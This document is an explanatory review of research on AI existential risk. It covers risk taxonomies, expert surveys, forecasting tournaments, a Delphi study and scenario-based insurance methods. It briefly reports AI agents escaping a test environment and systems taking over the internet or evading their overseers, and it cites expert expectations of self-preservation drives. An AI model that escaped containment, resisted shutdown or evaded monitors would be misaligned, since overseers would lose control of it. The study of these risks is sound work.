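One proposal is to separate four subjects that the usual definitions combine. The two mainly scientific ones are what makes a global catastrophe more likely and what makes human extinction more likely. The two ethical ones are how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. People with very different ethical views can agree that extinction would be terrible, so researchers could study its causes without first agreeing on what humanity should become. The 2023 statement on extinction fits this approach because it focuses on one outcome that almost everybody wants to avoid.

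Cremer and Kemp also criticise the leading books on existential risk for treating AI as a "seemingly homogenous hazard-cluster", although AI could do harm in many ways. They blame the habit of looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster planners divide a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. For AI, the hazard might be a model that finds security holes, the exposure might be hospitals that connect their equipment to the internet, and the vulnerability might be old, unpatched software. An official who considers only the hazard will think of restricting the model and may overlook the hospitals.

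They include the response because it can do damage too. Their example is the American reaction to the threat of nuclear war, which gave the president alone the power to launch the weapons. They fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers on an even larger scale.

Dividing the subject this way makes disagreements easier to see, but it does not remove values from the analysis. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and want democratic deliberation rather than a small group of specialists to settle disputes about values.

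### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 articles and recorded its assumptions on a shared coding sheet.

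Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games or standard tests. A "considerable proportion" brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy. The papers also tended to begin with AI and then move to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that matches people at most mental tasks, without explaining how one would become the other. Bareis and colleagues think much of the speculation enters through this shift.

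The reviewers found calculations of probabilities and dates throughout the literature. For example, Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini suggested that building AI systems around language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers criticise such figures for looking objective and making their authors seem like experts on the future.

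Their most important finding for the merging critique is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment, regulation or company interests on which AI development depends. An author who leaves all of these out in effect assumes that they will cause no delay. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in AI capability.

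The reviewers turned their findings into a heuristic, a list of questions for readers. The questions include whether an author relies on results from games and tests, whether the subject changes from AI to AGI, and what would prove that people had lost control. Others concern the expected shape of progress, the economic and political conditions it needs, and whether the author benefits from drawing attention to the danger. Readers could apply these questions to Amodei's warning that AI agents might take over the internet. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in how people see it. That is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

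The review has several limits. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every publication, and that critics of existential-risk arguments seem to publish elsewhere. The databases also leave out the blogs and books where much of the argument has taken place. The reviewers describe how common each assumption was without giving counts, so a reader cannot tell whether "considerable" means 20 papers or 50. The search took place almost two years before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, so the corpus contains nothing on the systems that worried people in 2026.

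Some of the criticism also does not address the strongest arguments for the framing. The paperclip story requires only a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal, and the machine need not be conscious. A paper that relies on machine sentience may be weak, but that does not count against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument does not depend on sentience.

### When "if" becomes "when"

Bareis and colleagues take one of their main objections from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's 2007 criticism of nanotechnology ethics. Writers on that subject would suppose, for example, that machines might one day build things atom by atom, and argue that society would then have to prepare for an age of abundance. They would end up calling for preparations to begin at once, without asking whether the supposition was likely. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". *Against nanoethics*,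 a blog post on his argument, adds that early ethical debate can make an untested possibility seem inevitable.

The same slip can greatly change the estimates in a debate about AI. The colleague thought that systems far more capable than people were only 20 per cent likely, but that they would probably escape control if they arrived. If the conversation moves on to what happens when such systems arrive, the 20 per cent is no longer counted, and a P(doom) of 10 per cent rises to almost 50 per cent without any new evidence.

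But people can keep the "if" and still want to act. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and Price's argument about the burden of proof works the same way. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Nordmann's objection applies more strongly to people who describe superintelligence as certain to arrive. It also weakens as more of the supposition comes true, and Amodei reported in 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

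Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found a similar sense of inevitability on all sides of the debate. They compared three texts: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's problem statement, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised communities. They examined which future each text presented as desirable, who would win and lose, what role technology would play, and how much people could change the outcome. Each text presented the future as more or less settled unless society adopted the remedy it proposed, whether a global halt, free markets or community control. A reader who accepts any one of these accounts has few policies left to choose from.

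Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same assumption in law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold treats computing power as a measure of danger, although much of the harm a model does depends on who uses it and for what. They would prefer regulators to monitor AI systems in use and reclassify those with worse results than expected.

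They chose one text per camp, and manifestos tend to be starker than their writers' own views. They also say they did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers. Their word "deterministic" seems too strong for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, since a doctor who says a patient will die without surgery is not denying that the patient has a choice. Regulating by observed results suits harms that people can survive and correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that extinction by AI would give anyone that chance.

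### Researchers who separate the pathways

Many researchers who take extinction seriously already separate the questions that critics accuse them of merging. In June 2023, within weeks of the statement on extinction, Critch and Russell published *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. They objected that most research on the subject had focused on a single AI system with the wrong goals.

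Their classification uses a series of yes-or-no questions. Is one group mainly responsible for creating the AI? Did the group expect it to have a large effect on society? Did it expect harm? Did it intend harm? Was it acting for a state? The answers lead to six types of risk: harms nobody in particular is responsible for, effects bigger than the creators expected, effects worse than they expected, harms they foresaw and accepted, criminal attacks, and attacks by states.

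One of the stories Critch and Russell use to illustrate these types is hard to assign to either Ada or Ben. Companies automate their management because automated firms are faster and cheaper. The fastest firms increasingly trade with one another, until mining, manufacturing and transport form a closed loop that no longer needs people. Life improves for years, and governments cannot agree on when to intervene. By the time the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The story could end in extinction, like the sudden catastrophe Ada fears, but it develops slowly and no AI system rebels, so laboratory inspectors looking for a deceptive model might find nothing wrong.

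*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all people. It divides them by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. It includes examples because people in policy debates kept asking "But how?". *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorts a much wider range of risks by cause. It began from a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and whether the cause was human intention, human error, the environment or the system itself.

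The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then classify what could prevent it. Progress might reach a technical limit, people might ban further development, the systems might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might control them reliably enough to stay safe. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. The advantage of this method is that optimists have to say which of the four they are relying on.

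In a commentary on their article, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that accumulative risk complicates the list. A technical limit would save humanity from a future superintelligence, but existing systems could go on weakening banks and governments. A serious accident might persuade people to ban AI that could suddenly seize power, but gradual decay may produce no such accident until it is too late, because a connected system can absorb small failures while it grows more fragile. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from each other when they ran short, so their difficulties did not prompt stricter rules.

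Vredenburgh's discussion of precaution also shows that people can separate risks too finely. As with Price's limit, a regulator who judges each new AI system on its own could approve a series of systems that together are too dangerous.

These classifications are good evidence that the field has more than one catastrophe in mind. They are a weaker defence of the public version of the framing, because the 2023 statement does not specify which of Critch and Russell's six types a law should address. The classifications also do not give the probability of each type, so a government would still have to decide how to divide its budget.

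### What podcast guests disagree about

If the label combined unrelated questions, optimists and pessimists might often be answering different ones. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested something close to this with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show on which scientists and technology executives often talk for two or three hours. Their corpus runs from April 2018 to March 2026 and includes all but two of the first 493 episodes.

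They had two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, independently summarise what each guest had said about the effects of AI and break the arguments into conclusions and supporting claims. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models classified each claim as a present or past fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value, and added unstated claims that a guest's argument needed to work.

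The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, and the researchers removed 40 in which both came from the same person. The models then classified the remaining 9,182 pairs by whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions. They labelled 7,526 pairs (82.0 per cent) as inconsistent, compared with 36.9 per cent for arguments about jobs and 25.7 per cent for arguments about human relationships.

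Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly contradict each other, far more often than people who argue about AI companions do, which counts against a strong version of the merging critique. But contradictory conclusions can rest on many different disagreements, so the researchers also looked for the claims where each pair of arguments diverged. In pairs where they could locate a disagreement, they found an average of about 1.7 root disagreements, meaning ones that did not depend on any of the others.

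| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disputes about definitions made up the remaining 4 per cent or so. Guests spent much of their time on facts but disagreed about them relatively little. Forecasts' share of the disagreements was more than twice their share of the claims. Values accounted for less of the disagreement than one might expect, given the hostility between the camps.

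One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. The models found seven disagreements between them, including three root disagreements. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat a rogue one, and whether the history of successful countermeasures is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about speed, control and recovery, which are three of the questions that the word "extinction" combines.

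Koçak and colleagues grouped the guests' arguments by the causes they described and found 38 mechanisms on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. The most common pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for people, appeared in only 14 arguments by 12 speakers. On this evidence, the weaker form of the merging critique is right, because the single dispute over whether AI threatens humanity contains dozens of disputes about how it might do so.

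The results describe the guests of one podcast, selected by one host. Legislators, trade unionists and people already harmed by AI might disagree about different things. The percentages are also percentages of conflicts, not of people, and one sweeping pessimistic conclusion can contradict all 87 optimistic ones and so add 87 conflicts. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated the uncertainty in the root disagreements, and there was still a clear excess of causal disputes, of 11.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 16.9). But some pairs compare a remark made before ChatGPT with one made in 2026, and the earlier speaker may have changed his mind.

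The language models are another source of error. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, after an earlier version of the extraction had done less well on the same 30 summaries. They were checking whether the models had represented the summaries faithfully, which is easier than deciding why two speakers disagree. On that harder task, two models working independently found the same conflict in about 74 per cent of cases, and they agreed on its type in about 85 per cent of those. The categories can also be doubtful. The models classed the dispute over whether past countermeasures are a guide to AI as one about facts, but someone else might call it a dispute about a forecast.

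The low figure for values needs particular caution because speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value claims unstated, and the models had to infer them. Two guests who both say extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about how much freedom or medical progress to give up to avoid it, and an interviewer may never ask them about this. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method did detect value conflicts in the debate about relationships, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to causes and forecasts.

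If they are right, evidence could settle more of the debate than its tone suggests. Researchers can watch whether AI improves gradually and test on a small scale whether one AI system can contain another. But the only direct test of whether people would get a second chance would be to lose control of AI and see whether anyone recovered.

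## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe guide policy?

Price's case for acting early depends on the experts' probabilities being roughly right, so a government would need a reason to believe one estimate over another. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has such a reason for estimates of the risk of extinction by AI.

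They write that if the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence before doing anything. They think people have stopped asking for evidence about AI risk because numbers usually come from some method and so seem more trustworthy than words. They also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts open AI models, because it takes something away from those who would have used them, and a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

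### What would justify a number

One possible justification for a probability is a record of similar cases, like an insurer's. Forecasters call these cases a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Two sensible choices might give a car insurer answers that differ by 20 per cent, which the insurer can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argues that even unprecedented political events have reference classes. No country had ever left the euro, for example, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement.

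People have suggested estimating the probability of extinction by AI from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A precise model can take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate the frequency of large ones from them. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it can't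 be used to estimate the risk of people losing control of AI.

A forecaster who has no past cases or model to rely on can still ask to be trusted because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for geopolitics, where forecasters have answered many similar questions, but reject it for extinction, because success in forecasting common events is weak evidence of good judgement about rare ones.

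### Calibration and rare events

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them, but the forecasts were too high if it rains on only 50. This test works because there are many days to check and rain is common.

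Suppose that Clara and Dev have equally good records on the weather and on elections, and that each assesses 100 unrelated disasters that could happen next year. Clara gives every disaster a 1 per cent chance, and Dev gives each one a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of them happens is 99 per cent if Dev is right and 37 per cent if Clara is right, so a year without disasters would be only weak evidence against her. It would take about 300 such forecasts without a single disaster to reject her figures by the usual statistical standard. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, because there is only one event to forecast and nobody would survive it to score them.

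An overall score can hide this kind of mistake. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Clara's penalty for each disaster that does not happen is 0.0001, and Dev's is practically zero. On an ordinary question, such as who will win an election, a forecaster who gave 70 per cent to the actual result would have a penalty of 0.09, and one who gave it 60 per cent would have 0.16. The difference of 0.07 equals 700 of Clara's penalties. She could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a hundredfold and still get a better overall score than Dev if her election forecasts were slightly more accurate.

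Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, each forecaster would have to answer about a trillion questions before the more accurate one had a 95 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, each would need to answer about a hundred million.

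These figures are enormous partly because of the choice of test. Counting how many of the 1 per cent forecasts came true could reveal the exaggeration with only a couple of thousand such forecasts. But nobody has that many resolved forecasts of rare AI disasters either, so the conclusion still holds.

The logarithmic score may also encourage high estimates, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks a risk lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent has good reason to report a figure near the top of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to become forecasters. They spend little time on why forecasters might underestimate the risk. In their view, anyone who wants to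 restrict freedom has to defend the high estimates, and nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

### How wording changes the answers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should have been close together. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

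A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it was not a chance result. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when the machines could do the work.

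The format of the question also affected the forecasts. When researchers gave the year by which they expected a given probability, their combined answers put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. The estimate was 34 years among researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years instead.

Grace and colleagues also asked three groups of researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, giving each group a different version of the question.

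| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so none was individually inconsistent, but a minister who compared the two medians would find that they contradict each other. The means are also much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. From the same answers, a newspaper could truthfully report that researchers' average estimate was 16 per cent or that the typical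 researcher said 5 per cent.

Ordinary people may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. When the graduates saw the odds of some very unlikely events before answering, their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them might be smaller.

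The 2023 forecasts are now out of date. Even then, the forecast date for tasks had moved 13 years closer in a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to AGI in the 2030s. Some heads of leading AI companies expected it within one to four years.

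Sarma and colleagues at RAND trust the common direction of these changes more than any one date. The dates forecast for AGI have not yet arrived, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are on it. They cite a review of 95 older predictions, in which experts' dates closely resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

An earlier date for AGI also leaves much of P(doom) uncertain. The researcher who thought very capable systems were 90 per cent likely this century would barely have to change that figure if they arrived in 2030 instead of 2060, and would still have to estimate the chances of escape and recovery separately.

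### A tournament and an argument

Forecasters might agree more if they had time to study the question and hear the other side. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the second half of 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. Over several months they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, and use its estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as evidence for their case.

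| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Participants' explanations contained little quantitative modelling, and many resembled stories anyone might tell about a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because training in forecasting has often mattered more than subject knowledge.

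In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's early questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI advances, but they could still be right that people would keep control of it. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the early questions and views about extinction, so the scores did not show which group to believe about that risk.

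In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, bringing together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12. The institute attributed much of the remaining gap to differences in general outlook, such as how quickly people thought the world could change and how much evidence they thought an unfamiliar claim needed.

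### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a simpler explanation: many sceptics have never come across the research they doubt. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

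People in the first cluster knew less about safety research. One term Field tested was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Of the experts, 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

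Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but the survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field had the experts read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning, and their opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect, although one short passage is not much information.

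The sample was also small. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

A different result from the survey may matter more for policy. Among the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a single probability would not show that an expert held both.

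### The 2026 Delphi study

A Delphi study looks for common ground by asking experts the same questions over several rounds and showing them one another's anonymous answers in between. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They divided AI risks into 24 kinds. Experts rated only the kinds they knew about, and for each one they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years.

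They did this twice. In one scenario, governments and companies carried on as before, and in the other they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
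| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI systems | about 17% | 9% |
| A race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With new precautions, five still had more than a 10 per cent chance, and none had less than a 5 per cent chance.

These figures are much higher than the tournament's, mainly because the threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the harms on their list already exceeded that amount each year. The forecasting tournaments they use for comparison set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and forecasters gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per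 cent by 2030. An official who knew only that "experts see a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe" could misjudge the number of deaths involved by a factor of 800.

The estimates for individual risks also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against doing this because they did not ask about combinations and the risks are probably connected. For instance, a race between developers could make dangerous capabilities more likely. If the 18 larger risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of what the panel believed and do not claim that catastrophes would happen that often.

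The panel may also have been biased towards worry. Many of its members had volunteered, and each rated the dangers they had chosen to study. The second scenario did not define "practical precautions", so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to put a probability on catastrophe still has to decide what to do. The first precaution in the earlier example was worth taking if the chance of the loss was above 0.5 per cent. A minister who rejects it for lack of reliable figures makes the same choice as one who is sure the chance is lower. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore argue that a government that refuses to name a probability still assumes one without stating it.

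A reader made a related objection in a comment on their essay. If nobody can forecast extinction, the reader asked, how could they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk? They had also advised governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the writer Scott Alexander's defence of assigning probabilities to unique events, but they object to using these particular figures to justify coercion. A court that acquits someone for lack of evidence is applying a rule about who has to prove what, not estimating that the chance of guilt is low. In the same way, a government could leave AI unrestricted because the case for restriction was unproven. Price used the courts to argue for the opposite burden of proof. More accurate forecasts would not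 settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about which mistake a government should try harder to avoid.

Rough estimates can still help set priorities. Suppose officials agree only that the chance of a pandemic started with the help of AI is between 1 and 10 per cent, and that the chance of an equally deadly accident with autonomous weapons is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. They can put the pandemic first without agreeing on an exact figure for either risk. The order would also stay the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

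A ranking of the risks would not be reliable if their ranges overlapped widely, as they do at the top of the Delphi list. The statistical margin around the panel's average runs from about 17 to 26 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 12 to 25 per cent for concentration of power, so readers cannot be very confident which is greater. Those margins measure only how precisely the study captured the panel's opinion, and the panel could be wrong.

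A government can use a ranking to decide which danger to deal with first, but not how much to give up to avoid it. A monitoring programme worth having at a probability of 0.005 per cent and a worldwide ban worth having only above 20 per cent could both address the top-ranked danger. To choose between them, the government would still need some idea of the probability, and of whether either measure would work, which the Delphi experts did not assess.

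### Writing the disaster before pricing it

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that someone has to think of a disaster before anyone can estimate its probability, and people tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen. Its proposal borrows from a US government terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a given wind. The insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

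For AI, the procedure would run as follows:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a nonprofit organisation, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, setting out who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and revise their estimates for those.
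4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events into an overall figure.
5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people travel before the system closes. To combine such a story with others, the agency multiplies the expected number of events per year by the average loss and then adds up the results. Here is how that might look with three invented sets of figures:

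| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent on a subway | 0.2% | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Long failure of a power grid | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million |
| AI agents take over much of the internet | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.54 billion a year. An analyst who relied on past events and had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each of these dangers unaided would on average miss 70 per cent of that total, or about $1.1 billion.

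Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes the story less likely, since a bomb on a particular corner is less likely than a bomb somewhere in the city. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can admire a frightening story and still give it a probability close to zero. The separation therefore guards against panic as well as complacency, but only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are equally anxious, the procedure could lead to restrictions that the true risk would not justify.

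The stories could be useful even if nobody trusted the probabilities. A good story contains at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, the AI company might have noticed the terrorist's questions and warned the police, who could have checked laboratories for the materials. A government can look for such points without deciding whether the chance of the attack is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

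The procedure does not supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they can work out from buildings, wages and medical bills. For AI, they would also have to estimate how often an unprecedented event will happen. If they raised their estimate of the chance of the internet takeover from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the total in the example would rise from $1.54 billion to $10.54 billion, and there are no past takeovers to show which figure is better. The mathematical model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes these errors average out to zero. If underwriters shared a bias, more rounds would make the total look more reliable without making it more accurate.

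Carpenter and colleagues have proposed the procedure but not yet tried it. They recognise that writers may keep inventing disasters like the ones they already know, and that one disaster can set off others, which their simple model ignores. Publishing the stories also carries risks, because terrorists could learn from them and a misaligned AI system could avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for. Keeping some stories secret would reduce these risks, but fewer people could then check those stories. By design, the procedure counts only sudden losses, so the slow decay that Ben fears would add nothing to the total until it ended in a crash.

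## Does the framing divide developers and states into trustworthy and reckless ones?

A government may want to know who could cause an AI catastrophe even if it cannot say how likely one is. Society can tolerate some careless users of most technologies. A reckless driver, for example, may kill several people, but a court can then take away their licence. If one careless developer could end humanity, the good conduct of all the others would not prevent it, and punishment afterwards would be impossible. Policy then shifts from regulating how people use AI to deciding who may have it.

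Suppose 20 companies can each build a system capable of causing extinction, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is about 18 per cent. With three companies, it would be about 3 per cent. A single reckless company with a 20 per cent chance would be more dangerous than the 20 careful ones together. This is why a nonproliferation policy is appealing, since it would keep the number of developers small and exclude the most reckless.

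The government could also reach 3 per cent by keeping all 20 companies and cutting the risk from each to 0.15 per cent, through rules that applied to them all. The extinction framing is compatible with either approach. But a frightened government may prefer to choose companies by reputation, because that is quicker than measuring how safe each one is.

### Cautious and incautious actors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drew this distinction explicitly in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He divided the companies and governments that might build very powerful AI into cautious actors, who take the danger of misaligned systems very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He compared them to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine could kill everybody. The cautious racers have to move fast enough that nobody can overpower them,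 but slowly enough not to set off a mine. He hoped the cautious actors would together be strong enough to "contain" the others, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

Several of his measures require someone to decide who belongs in which group. Cautious actors would publish their safety techniques, but might show demonstrations of dangerous capabilities only to selected people. Governments would look for dangerous projects around the world, and in an emergency they might have to take drastic action on limited information. The methods he mentions for stopping other countries' weapons programmes run from sanctions to cyberattacks and military force, so putting a country in the wrong group could itself be disastrous.

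The essay also contains good reasons to doubt such judgements. Karnofsky described two companies, neither of them reckless, that would both love to move slowly but race because each worries that the other is less careful. In a footnote he warned that a developer could easily be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than anyone else's. He also wanted companies to commit not to deploy any system that failed agreed tests for danger, and governments to turn those commitments into regulations and treaties, which would bind cautious and careless companies alike.

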